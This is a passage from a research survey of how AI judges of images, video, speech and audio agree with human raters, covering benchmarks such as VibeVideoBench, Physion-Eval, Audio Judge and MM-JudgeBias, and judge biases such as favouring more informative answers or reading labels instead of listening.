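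One of these mistakes comes from a shortcut, in which a judge relies on a cue such as the presence of pictures instead of assessing the content. Some pairs in the visual reasoning task compared a text-only solution with one that also contained pictures. GPT-5 chose the better solution 88.2% of the time when it contained pictures, but only 38.9% of the time when it was text only, which is worse than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller bias, choosing the better solution 85% to 87% of the time in the first case and 67% to 72% in the second. This bias would make a judge look more accurate on a benchmark where the better solutions usually contained pictures.

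### Overall quality of longer videos

Judges from late 2026 rank video systems very well but are much less reliable when judging single videos. In *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote programs that produce complete videos with sound, including lessons, charts that tell a story, and explanations of research papers. The 239 tasks require videos eight seconds to 15 minutes long.

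Three AI judges scored the videos. Two were single models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which watched the videos with sound, at four frames per second for videos of up to 150 seconds and at lower rates for longer ones. The third combined GPT-5.6 Sol, which assessed sampled frames, with a Qwen model that assessed the sound. Each judge answered about 54 pass-or-fail questions per task and gave five quality scores. Human annotators compared pairs of videos without knowing which agents had made them.

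The judges' average scores ranked the nine agents in the same order as people did, except that the last two places were swapped (Spearman correlation 0.98). On single pairs of videos, the average scores agreed with people 73.3% of the time. Agreement was higher when the two scores were further apart. It was 63% when they differed by less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale, and 86% when they differed by at least 0.5 points. A developer could therefore send close cases to people.

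These percentages exclude pairs on which the judge gave a tie, which makes a large difference for some judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash also agreed with people 73.3% of the time, but it gave a tie on 46% of the pairs for which people had a preference, so it chose the human favourite in only about 40% of those pairs.

The annotators could also mark both videos in a pair as bad. The judges gave videos marked this way an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as the others. A developer who set a minimum score for release would therefore accept many videos that people reject, even though the same scores rank agents well. Absolute results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. One set of judges found that 93.3% of Claude Opus 5.5's videos met every core requirement, while another found that 51.9% did.

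The judges' disagreement with people probably comes partly from averaging five quality scores, one of which is audio. A missing soundtrack can ruin a video for a viewer but has a limited effect on that average. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the soundtrack in 48 of its 213 playable videos. The judges penalised this agent mainly on audio, but they still preferred its videos 16 percentage points more often than people did.

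The 73% agreement is close to what Gemini 3 Pro achieved on pairs of images a year earlier. The tasks are too different to tell whether judges improved over that year.

### Narrow questions about what a video shows

Judges agree with human raters more often when the question has a visible answer. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a generated video and a list of possible outcomes, and told it to pick the outcome the video showed, even if it was physically wrong. The model could also answer "unclear". It chose the human label for 79% of 600 videos. In *AxE* (2026), a benchmark of specific events in generated videos, the judge agreed with people on 87% of 578 pairs of events, with a kappa of 0.72.

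*Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) used a similarly narrow question, whether a video follows the new prompt when the prompt changes partway through. Three open models each agreed with human labels on 84% or 85% of 200 videos. Qwen3-VL-8B did about as well as a version four times its size, so a small judge may be enough for a question like this.

The three judges agreed with each other more often, on 91% to 93% of the videos. They may have made some of the same mistakes, but part of the difference could also be because the annotator watched each video in full, while the judges received only short stretches after the change of prompt.

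Scores are harder to interpret than answers to yes-or-no questions. For *WMEval* (2026), three people and a judge rated 126 videos of simulated environments on the same scale. The judge ranked the five sources almost exactly as people did, but scored the weakest ones much too high. It gave one generator 0.78 where people gave 0.52, while both gave the reference footage about 0.9. In *InteracVid* (2026), which tests videos of people responding in live chats, the judge scored the worst outputs lower than people did. A correction for one judge and task may therefore make scores less accurate on another.

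### Physical errors

Judges have done much worse at noticing when a video breaks the laws of physics. For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues started from 2,486 real videos, each showing a clear physical process. About 70% were filmed by an outside observer, and the rest were first-person videos of kitchen work. Five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, made their own versions from each video's first frame and a caption, producing 12,718 clips in total.

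Two trained experts checked each generated clip separately, and a senior expert settled any disagreements. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips. Plain accuracy would therefore be a poor measure of a judge, since a judge that marked every clip as flawed would score high.

To compare judges with ordinary viewers, the researchers mixed generated clips that had clear errors with an equal number of real clips. Sixteen untrained people labelled clips as realistic or unrealistic, giving more than 12,000 judgments. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several versions of Gemini, answered the same question.

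The table gives Youden's J, which is the percentage of real clips that a rater calls realistic minus the percentage of flawed clips that they call realistic. For example, a rater who calls 95% of real clips and 60% of flawed clips realistic has a J of 35%.

| Rater | J, third person | J, first person |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, range over five generators | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
| Best model | 19.1% | 9.8% |

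The models' main problem was accepting flawed clips as realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed over 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the flawed first-person ones. Many models rated nearly every clip realistic, including some in which objects passed through each other or motion reversed for no reason.

People also made many mistakes. Their lowest J, 24.9%, was for third-person clips from the generator Kling 2.5. At that score, viewers who wrongly rejected 10% of the real clips would have caught only about 35% of the flawed ones. The best model was therefore not very far behind people on third-person clips, but it clearly failed on first-person video. The test also somewhat favours people, because the researchers chose clips with clearly visible errors and a judge gets no credit for finding errors that people overlook.

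Giving the models more frames did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the rate for Gemini 3.0 Pro from one frame per second to five and then ten, its J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 13.7% to 10.5% and then 8.1%. On first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, its J rose from 3.7% to 5.6% and then fell to 4.1%, while human viewers reached 58.5%. Giving GPT-5.2 48 frames instead of 12 changed its J by about one percentage point or less.

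Letting models reason for longer before answering added at most two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder may discard the brief, fine details that reveal an error, so further reasoning cannot recover them. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that the language model receives these details and fails to use them. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did better when the physical process was fast or violent, which suggests that they detect only the more dramatic errors. Other projects, such as *PhysicsLENS*, try to improve results by changing the judge.

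All ten models are older than the judges in *VibeVideoBench*, and newer models may do better on the same clips. The high agreement in that benchmark is not evidence of this, because its videos are mostly animations and graphics and its annotators rated overall quality.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one generated clip, a piece of ice sprays water without a cause and later grows while it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a physical error, but it gave the wrong time and blamed a nonexistent shadow. Comparing only yes-or-no labels would count this as agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues found similar invented explanations in other clips. Asking the judge for the time and cause of each error exposes some of these cases. Experiments such as *Ego2Act* alter the evidence to see whether the verdict changes.

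### Fine movements of the body

Agreement can also disappear as a task becomes more detailed. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Flash with 60 people as judges of human figures animated by systems that turn text descriptions into movement. Some descriptions named a single action, others named a sequence of actions, and the most detailed specified what individual body parts should do at particular times.

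| Measure | Single action | Sequence of actions | Individual body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Judge made the human choice | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correlation on single clips | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Correlation across systems | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

The kappas imply that chance agreement was about a third, as expected when choosing the best of three, so 40% accuracy on body parts is close to guessing. For sequences of actions, the judge was wrong on almost half of the individual choices, but its preferences among systems matched people's perfectly.

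That perfect correlation is weak evidence because each column compares only three systems, and a judge that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. The negative correlation for body parts is equally uncertain. The decline on single clips is more convincing because every instance-level measure shows it, but the samples are small. Each level also used different systems, so the added detail may not be the only cause of the decline.

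Cao and colleagues link the decline to the same model's weaknesses in answering questions about movement. In another part of the study, models had to correct captions with deliberate mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Flash located 76.8% of the mistakes but corrected only 44.9%. A model can apparently notice that a description is wrong without being able to tell what the figure is doing.

Human labels for movement can also be unreliable. Before creating their own benchmark, the researchers asked three experts to answer 150 questions from an older one, HumanMotionQA. On average, the experts gave the official answer 52.9% of the time, and all three gave it for only 34.3% of the questions. Even when experts rated their confidence at least four out of five, they matched the official answer only 65.5% of the time.

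Many of the disputed questions had more than one defensible answer. "Move right" could mean the viewer's right or the figure's, and a person stretching out a hand also moves an arm. A judge could understand the video and still lose points on such questions. Researchers can discard disputed cases, as Hu and colleagues did for images, but the results then cover only the cases people agree on.

### Edited videos and robot videos

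Edits that change how soft materials move are another difficult case. Qu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rigid*, collected 180 videos of things such as cloth, hair, flames and liquids. When an editing model fails on them, limbs may stretch like rubber, objects suddenly appear, or textures seem to melt. Older automatic measures judge such edits poorly. Pixel comparisons can penalise a correct change of shape, and text similarity can be high even when the motion is impossible.

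Qu and colleagues' replacement uses a vision-language judge to assess whether the edit follows the instruction, whether the movement suits the material, and whether it is coherent over time. The final score is the geometric mean of the three results, so high results on two questions cannot offset a very low result on the other. The researchers compared several judges with five human annotators on a sample drawn from 60 videos. Some of the commercial judges gave consistently lower scores than people, but their rankings were consistent with the human ones. The researchers therefore mainly compare scores from the same judge.

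To answer the question about coherence, the judge receives a coloured map of the motion between the first, middle and last frames of a clip, which has 60 frames as standard. If an object disappears after the first frame and returns before the middle one, the map does not show the disappearance. Agreement on rankings could hide this weakness.

Developers can check robot videos without a vision-language judge because they know the robot's dimensions and the positions of the cameras. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with two measures. KIVA estimates where the robot's joints are in each frame, looks for parts that change length and for sudden jerks, and compares the results with those for real footage. RIGIS checks whether several camera views fit together as one three-dimensional scene.

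Both measures matched people better than the vision-language judges did. KIVA's agreement with human labels of physically impossible videos was 25.8% higher than that of the strongest judges, and RIGIS had a 130% higher Spearman correlation with human preferences. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how closely either measure matched people. For example, a correlation that rose from 0.2 to 0.46 would also be 130% higher. KIVA also had an advantage because the researchers used human labels to set its pass mark for each type of robot.

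A check of visual quality can easily miss the errors that these measures detect. Le Thien and colleagues tested nine methods for speeding up video generators and found that some preserved the look of a video while distorting the robot or the scene. If a robot learns from generated footage, an arm that changes length is a serious error even if the video looks convincing. Measuring the arm is a good way to catch this error, but it requires knowing the arm's true length, and such measurements are rarely available for videos in general.

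## Comparing judges with human raters on speech and other audio

AI judges can rank speech generators almost as people do, but how often they agree with people about single recordings depends on the question. They agree fairly well when one of two recordings clearly fits an instruction better, but poorly when the difference is the stress on one word or when neither recording is better. People also disagree about speech, sometimes so much that a judge agrees with individual raters more than the raters agree with each other.

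### What a transcript leaves out

Listeners can judge the words, their pronunciation, the emotion, the timing of pauses and replies, and how natural the voice sounds. They can also tell whether a character keeps the same voice, and hear artifacts such as clicks and distortion. A transcript loses most of this. Even the mispronunciation of a name can be lost, because speech recognition software may write the name correctly.

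Many audio tasks can be done from a transcript alone. *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of 14 audio-language models, also tested three simple systems that converted speech to text and passed it to a language model. One of them ranked sixth out of 17, partly because its speech recogniser was more accurate on noisy audio. The simple systems did badly on tasks without speech, such as identifying music. *AHELM* mostly tested how well models understand audio, not how well they judge it. But a judge that reads transcripts has the same limits, so it matters whether a judge heard the recordings or read text about them.

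### Speaking style

*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) tested two AI judges that took recordings as input. Four speech generators each spoke 20 sentences, with instructions to do things such as stress a certain word, change pace partway through or sob. Four people and both AI judges scored the results from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the words were wrong, and scores from 2 to 5 meant the speech had none, a few, most or all of the requested style features. Each AI judge's score combined five separate answers.

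Scores from pairs of human raters had an average correlation of 0.596. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.640 with those of individual raters, compared with 0.355 for GPT-4o audio.

As with votes on videos, a judge can match single raters better than they match each other. Suppose each person's scores mix a shared opinion with independent quirks, and have a correlation of *c* with the shared opinion. Two raters then have a correlation of *c*² with each other. The raters' correlation of 0.596 implies a *c* of about 0.77. A judge's correlation with a single rater is *c* times its correlation with the shared opinion, so Gemini's correlation with the shared opinion is 0.640 / 0.77, or about 0.83, which is higher than a single rater's 0.77. Combining five answers probably helped by averaging out some of the judge's randomness.

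Under the same assumptions, the average of all four people's ratings would correlate at 0.92 with the shared opinion. Gemini could therefore replace one rater on this task but not the whole panel, and GPT-4o audio, at 0.46, could replace neither.

In another task, the generators acted out dialogues, and people and judges rated one-minute excerpts for style. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.253. Gemini's correlation with people was 0.319 and GPT-4o audio's was 0.305, so both judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, though human agreement was low.

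The judges also differed widely from human raters when deciding whether a dialogue was likely to come from real people. GPT-4o audio accepted 96% of the dialogues generated by GPT-4o mini audio, while the human raters accepted 43%. Gemini accepted 1% of the dialogues generated by Step-Audio, while the human raters accepted 25%.

### Choosing between two recordings

How a judge receives the recordings can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o audio answer a question about each pair of recordings. The basic format presented the two recordings as separate files. The format with the best average result joined them into one continuous recording and added four solved examples, also joined together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

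| Question | Separate files | Joined, with examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations of a word match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which recording is faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which English speech is more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which Mandarin speech has better quality? | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Which Thai speech has better pronunciation? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

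Joining the two recordings into one file, without any examples, raised accuracy on pronunciation from 46% to 66%. The judge received the same sound in both formats, so its low score with separate files came from how it used the sound rather than from missing information. A correct transcript also helped with pronunciation, but accuracy on speed fell to 39.1%. The errors on speed came partly from a bias towards the later recording. For 49.2% of the pairs, the judge called the second recording faster in both orders.

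In *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), judges also hear both recordings, and they decide which better fits a requested style, speed, emphasis, age or gender. They can call a tie, which is the right answer for pairs where both recordings fit or neither does. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five judges, with people, who rated 50 pairs for each quality.

| Quality | Gemini, one fits better | People, one fits better | Gemini, tie | People, tie |
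|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 79.0% | 86.0% | 18.0% | 85.3% |
| Emphasis | 82.3% | 95.3% | 19.3% | 76.0% |
| Age | 77.5% | 66.7% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| Gender | 84.9% | 86.0% | 43.4% | 75.3% |

Most of the gap between Gemini and people comes from pairs that people rated as ties but Gemini did not. *SpeechCritic* (2026) likewise found that Gemini called fewer ties than people did. Missing a tie does little harm when a developer only needs one of two equally good recordings, but in training it rewards differences that people can't hear or don't care about.

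The words also affected Gemini's judgments of style. It was right 83.8% of the time when both recordings contained the same words, but only 36.6% of the time when the words differed, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People were right about 85% of the time in both cases. The pattern reversed for emphasis, where Gemini did better when the words differed (56.4%) than when they were the same (43.5%). Jeon and colleagues suggest that Gemini is poor at detecting stress on a single word, and that differences in the rhythm of whole sentences may have helped it when the words differed.

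Gemini did best on speed, which had no ties, scoring 88.9% compared with 91.0% for people. GPT-4o audio scored 77.6%, far better than in the tests by Manakul and colleagues, probably because these pairs were easier. They contained the same sentence at speeds that the original dataset had labelled as different, whereas Manakul and colleagues used ordinary readings by one speaker. A judge's results for "speed" or "emotion" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the differences were.

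### Tone and manner in conversations

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI judges rated spoken replies in multi-turn conversations. The tests covered the meaning of the words, tone and manner, and background sound. The judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, heard the recordings in one version of the test and read transcripts with notes about the sound, such as "[laughs]", in the other.

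On non-verbal cues, the correlation between the AI judges' ratings and people's ratings fell to almost zero when the judges heard the recordings, but was often above 0.85 when they read notes about the recordings. The judges could apparently decide whether a laugh suited the conversation, but only if the notes mentioned it. Good agreement when judges read the notes is therefore not evidence that they can hear tone, and any mistake in the notes would carry over into the verdict.

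The near-zero result seems to conflict with Gemini's correlation of 0.640 on speaking styles. One likely reason is that Chiang and colleagues told the judge which style to listen for, while a reply in a conversation can suit the situation in many ways. Explicit criteria also helped in *MTalk-Bench*, where judges agreed with people more consistently when answering yes-or-no questions about one reply than when choosing between two. When systems were closely matched, the judges' choices often differed from people's, and collecting more comparisons did little to show which system was better.

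In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 152 conversations with a customer-support agent, using audio from both sides. For six of eight qualities, its score was within one point of the average of three human raters in 60% to 94% of conversations. The 94% was for handling accents, but a judge that gave every conversation a 5 would do about as well on that quality, because the human raters gave an average of 4.86 out of 5.

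The raters could hardly distinguish these conversations. The correlation between raters was 0.01 for clarity of speech, and the highest for any quality was 0.27, for sound quality during interruptions. Deliberately added artifacts gave a clearer test. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the signal, the average human score for audio clarity fell by at least a point in all eight, while Gemini's fell that much in none. Gemini did lower its score for natural delivery in four of them, so it seems to have detected a problem but scored it under a different quality.

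The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as the older model, but its scores for audio clarity were on average 1.5 points lower than people's. A pass mark chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

### Acted scenes

Judges from late 2026 still disagree with people fairly often on expressive speech. *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare generated scenes with real recordings of the same scripts. The scenes lasted 43 seconds on average and had about seven turns. The judge heard each pair in both orders, and a generator won only if the judge preferred its version both times.

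Human annotators compared the same pairs and could call a tie. Two verdicts counted as full agreement if they matched, half if only one was a tie, and none if they were opposite preferences.

| Quality | Single annotators | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Rhythm and fluency of a line | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Expressiveness of a line | 66.0% | 71.9% |
| Natural interaction | 73.1% | 81.6% |
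| Fluency across turns | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| Immersion in the scene | 69.3% | 76.2% |

These figures look better than they are, because a judge that always called a tie would score at least 50%. The judge agrees more with the consensus than with single annotators, partly because individual quirks cancel out and partly because the researchers dropped cases where no two annotators agreed. For instruction following, using the consensus raised agreement by less than one point, so individual quirks explain little of the disagreement there, and the judge probably applies a different standard. The judge agreed with people more on whole scenes than on single lines, although each consensus figure is based on only 38 to 69 cases.

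### Judges that read labels instead of listening

A judge can sometimes agree well with listeners without hearing the audio, if it has good labels. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma et al., 2026) evaluates written descriptions of how someone speaks. Three open language models scored how well each description matched labels for the speaker's gender, accent, pitch, speed and emotion, and for the background noise. Thirteen people, who heard the audio but didn't see the labels, chose the better of two descriptions for each of 100 recordings.

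The judges' average score favoured the same description as the human majority in 85.9% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.717. Two listeners agreed with each other 67.3% of the time, so a typical listener sided with the majority in at most about 80% of pairs. The judges therefore predicted the majority choice better than a typical listener did.

The judges agreed with the majority more often when the gap between the two scores was larger. They matched it on 11 of the 15 pairs with the smallest gaps (73.3%) and 14 of the 15 with the largest (93.3%). *VibeVideoBench* showed the same pattern for video.

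The result depends on the labels, many of which came from people. A developer checking newly generated speech has no such labels, and would need people or another model to listen first. Agreement with human raters does not by itself show what a judge based its verdict on. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, warn that even a judge with access to the sound may rely on supplied labels instead of listening.

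### Rankings of speech systems

Judges rank speech systems much better than their verdicts on single recordings would suggest. Manakul and colleagues collected 508 human judgments on 13 systems that answered spoken requests, some of which called for a particular accent, emotion or sound effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash listened to the answers and produced a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.846 with the human ranking. The correlation rose to 0.912 when three versions of the judge voted, one assessing only the words, one the sound quality and one the manner of speaking. GPT-4o audio still reached 0.731 with a single prompt, although it had been near chance at judging speed and pronunciation when given recordings as separate files.

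The same judge reached 0.902 on spoken versions of chatbot answers, where people voted on the content. It preferred longer answers when people saw no difference, but this bias hardly affected the ranking because it did not favour particular systems. The judges that read labels also ranked 14 captioning systems much as listeners did, with a correlation of 0.895.

High correlations with human ratings are easier to reach when some systems are much better than others. In the speaking-style study, people and both judges ranked GPT-4o audio first among the four generators. People gave the other three average scores between 2.15 and 2.39, and Gemini ranked those three in a different order than people did.

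### Music and environmental sound

There is little evidence on AI judges of music and environmental sound. *DRAMA-Eval* leaves out music, sound effects and background ambience. *MTalk-Bench* uses background sounds to test whether a conversational model responds sensibly to its surroundings, not whether a generated sound is convincing.

The closest comparison is in the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 200 clips from speech generators. The judge agreed with human experts on 76.2% of decisions about acoustic events, with a kappa of 0.47. Detecting an event is a narrower task than judging its quality. AnyAudio-Judge, trained to judge speech, sound effects, music and mixtures of them, checks whether the audio meets each requirement in an instruction. Such a judge might confirm that a recording contains the requested piano but be unable to assess how well it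 is played.

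## Altering the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

To find out what a judge's verdict depends on, researchers alter the evidence and run the judge again. They may remove a picture, plant an error in a video or attach a false label to a recording, while keeping everything else the same. In these tests, many judges relied heavily on text even when they had a picture or a recording. One video judge caught about half of the errors visible in a single frame, but very few of those visible only across several frames.

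### Two kinds of alteration

Some alterations should lower the score, such as replacing a photo of a dog with one of a bridge when the answer describes a dog. Others, such as slightly brightening the photo, should not change the score. Researchers need both kinds, because a judge that lowers its score after any edit would pass every test of the first kind, and a judge that gives everything 8 out of 10 would pass every test of the second.

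Because researchers make the edits themselves, they know which way the score should move. Careful studies still have people check that each edit has the intended effect. An edit can also change more than intended. An image editor that adds a sixth finger to a hand may blur the background, and the blur may affect the score. Scores can differ between runs on the same input, so it is useful to score an unedited copy as a control.

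### Judging without the picture

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the picture from two benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two written answers about an image. One was *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, and the other was VL-RewardBench, which keeps only cases that several smaller models got wrong. The researchers first corrected human labels that they considered mistaken. They define

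image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. None of the six judges tested gained as much as three percentage points from the image, and two did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, the image added two to four points.

Low image reliance may simply mean that the better answer is often recognisable from the text. To investigate, Zou and colleagues looked at informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people made the same choice 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then define

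informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one.

The table shows the results on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, where "better" means the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
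| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

Difficulty alone cannot explain an accuracy of 26%, because random guessing on these pairs would be right half the time. The bias is easy to miss in overall accuracy because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. Always choosing the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time, slightly more often than any of the eight judges Zou and colleagues tested on this benchmark. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to about 56%.

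Some judges made these mistakes even though they could answer the question themselves. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, and the name did not appear in the picture. One answer gave an invented name and claimed it was written on a bench. When asked directly, the model answered that the name could not be determined, but as a judge it chose the answer with the invented name. Zou and colleagues give several such examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many of the errors are like this.

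More informative answers tend to be longer, so length could have explained the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and extra words, and kept only pairs whose two answers were then within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains only part of it.

Differences in taste may explain some of the rest. Zou and colleagues assume that people who preferred the less informative answer did so because it was more correct, but some may have preferred a concise reply. Common instructions also ask judges to reward depth and detail along with accuracy.

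### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the better answer was less informative, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge had started to reject correct details because its own answer did not mention them.

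Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this problem by building the reference from the two candidate answers. The judge checks each answer against the image, fixes errors and removes claims that the image does not support. For example, if an answer mentions a Boeing 747 but the exact model isn't visible, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner". It then merges the corrected answers into one reference and compares the original answers with it.

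BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by up to 9.8 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. The weakest models gained less than four points, probably because they can correct fewer errors. In a test with one open model, BIRCH about doubled the judging time.

Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right only 45.3% of the time when the better answer was less informative, still below chance. In one failure, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge copied the error into its reference. In another, the reference was correct but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

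### Missing and mismatched inputs

Newer judges differ widely in how they react to a missing picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,804 samples from 29 benchmarks. Each judge received a question, usually with a picture, and scored a written answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then altered the inputs in nine ways and had the judge score the same answer again.

Five of the alterations should lower the score. The measure for these is

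(original score − new score) / (original score − 1),

averaged over the samples, with increases counted as zero. A result of 1 means that every score fell to the minimum. For the four alterations that should make no difference, the measure is 1 minus the size of the change divided by the largest change possible, so 1 means that the scores stayed the same.

| Alteration | Average | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
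|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score should fall** | | | | |
| Black image instead of the picture | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| No question | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| No question and a black image | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| **Score should stay the same** | | | | |
| Caption of the picture added to the question | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
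| Unrelated picture added to a text-only task | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Harmless change to the picture's appearance | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Words from the question written on the picture | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Almost every judge detected when the question had been swapped for an unrelated one, which it could do by comparing the question with the answer as text. Many judges did much worse when the picture was swapped, where they had to compare text with an image. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 handled both well, so this weakness is not common to all recent models. GPT-5.1's scores barely fell even when it had neither the question nor the picture. At its average of 0.20, an answer that first scored 9 would still get about 7.4.

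The stability results look better than they are. For an answer that first scored 9, a value of 0.86 means the score changed by about 1.1 points, which could easily reverse a comparison between two good answers.

A judge without a picture may be unable to give a sensible score, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges and allowed them to abstain. The judges abstained on 6% to 26% of the samples, and their overall results on the rest were slightly lower. However, abstaining is often the right response to missing evidence, so excluding those samples leaves out some of the judges' best decisions.

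Telling the judges to inspect each input separately before giving a score also helped. It raised the average across the nine alterations from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed it for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained as a judge.

### Changed verdicts that cancel out

An irrelevant picture can change many verdicts without changing overall accuracy. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to give each of 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. Each model labelled every sentence without a picture, with a picture of the meaning used in the sentence, and with a picture of the opposite meaning. The researchers told the models to ignore the picture.

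Adding a picture with the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one with the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. The models always chose their most probable label, so random sampling does not explain this. Agreement with the human majority stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% because the pictures corrected about as many labels as they made wrong. The changes did not follow the pictures' content. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown.

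So a score near zero on Zou and colleagues' measure of image reliance means that the picture did not improve accuracy overall but may still have changed many individual verdicts. Stability alone is not enough either, since a model could pass Omar and colleagues' test by giving every sentence the same label.

### Planted errors in images

A judge that detects the removal of a whole picture may still miss a small error. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted 40 kinds of error in written answers and generated images, producing more than 4,000 cases. An image might show a blue car instead of a red one, a misspelt sign, or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked every case. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

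When the judges scored generated images one at a time with a simple prompt, 46% to 55% of the flawed images got the same score as the original. When they compared each flawed image with its original, they failed to choose the original in 32% to 36% of cases. Listing the criteria separately reduced that failure rate to 18–26%. Errors of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect, which is consistent with the poor results in *Physion-Eval*.

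The comparisons gave the judges an unusual advantage because the two images were nearly identical apart from the planted error. Two images from a generator usually differ in many ways, so an error stands out less.

With the simple prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 54% of the images with planted errors, but also for 45% of those with harmless edits, so much of the apparent detection may be a reaction to any edit, or random variation. In comparisons with separate criteria, harmless edits left the verdict unchanged in only 11% to 19% of cases.

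Sometimes a judge mentioned an error in its explanation but did not lower the score. Khan and colleagues found more of these cases when judges scored one output at a time than when they compared two. A developer could catch a few of the missed errors by reading the explanations, but most would still go unnoticed.

### Errors within and between video frames

*EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) studies first-person videos of hands doing household tasks, such as packing a toothbrush and toothpaste into a travel case. Its benchmark has 110 tasks and 2,640 videos, including 660 recordings of people. Its judge, which runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash, divides each goal into steps and checks whether each step gets done and whether objects behave plausibly. Both sets of checks stop at the first failure, because applying every check raised the final scores by 6.8 points on average and moved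 them further from human ratings.

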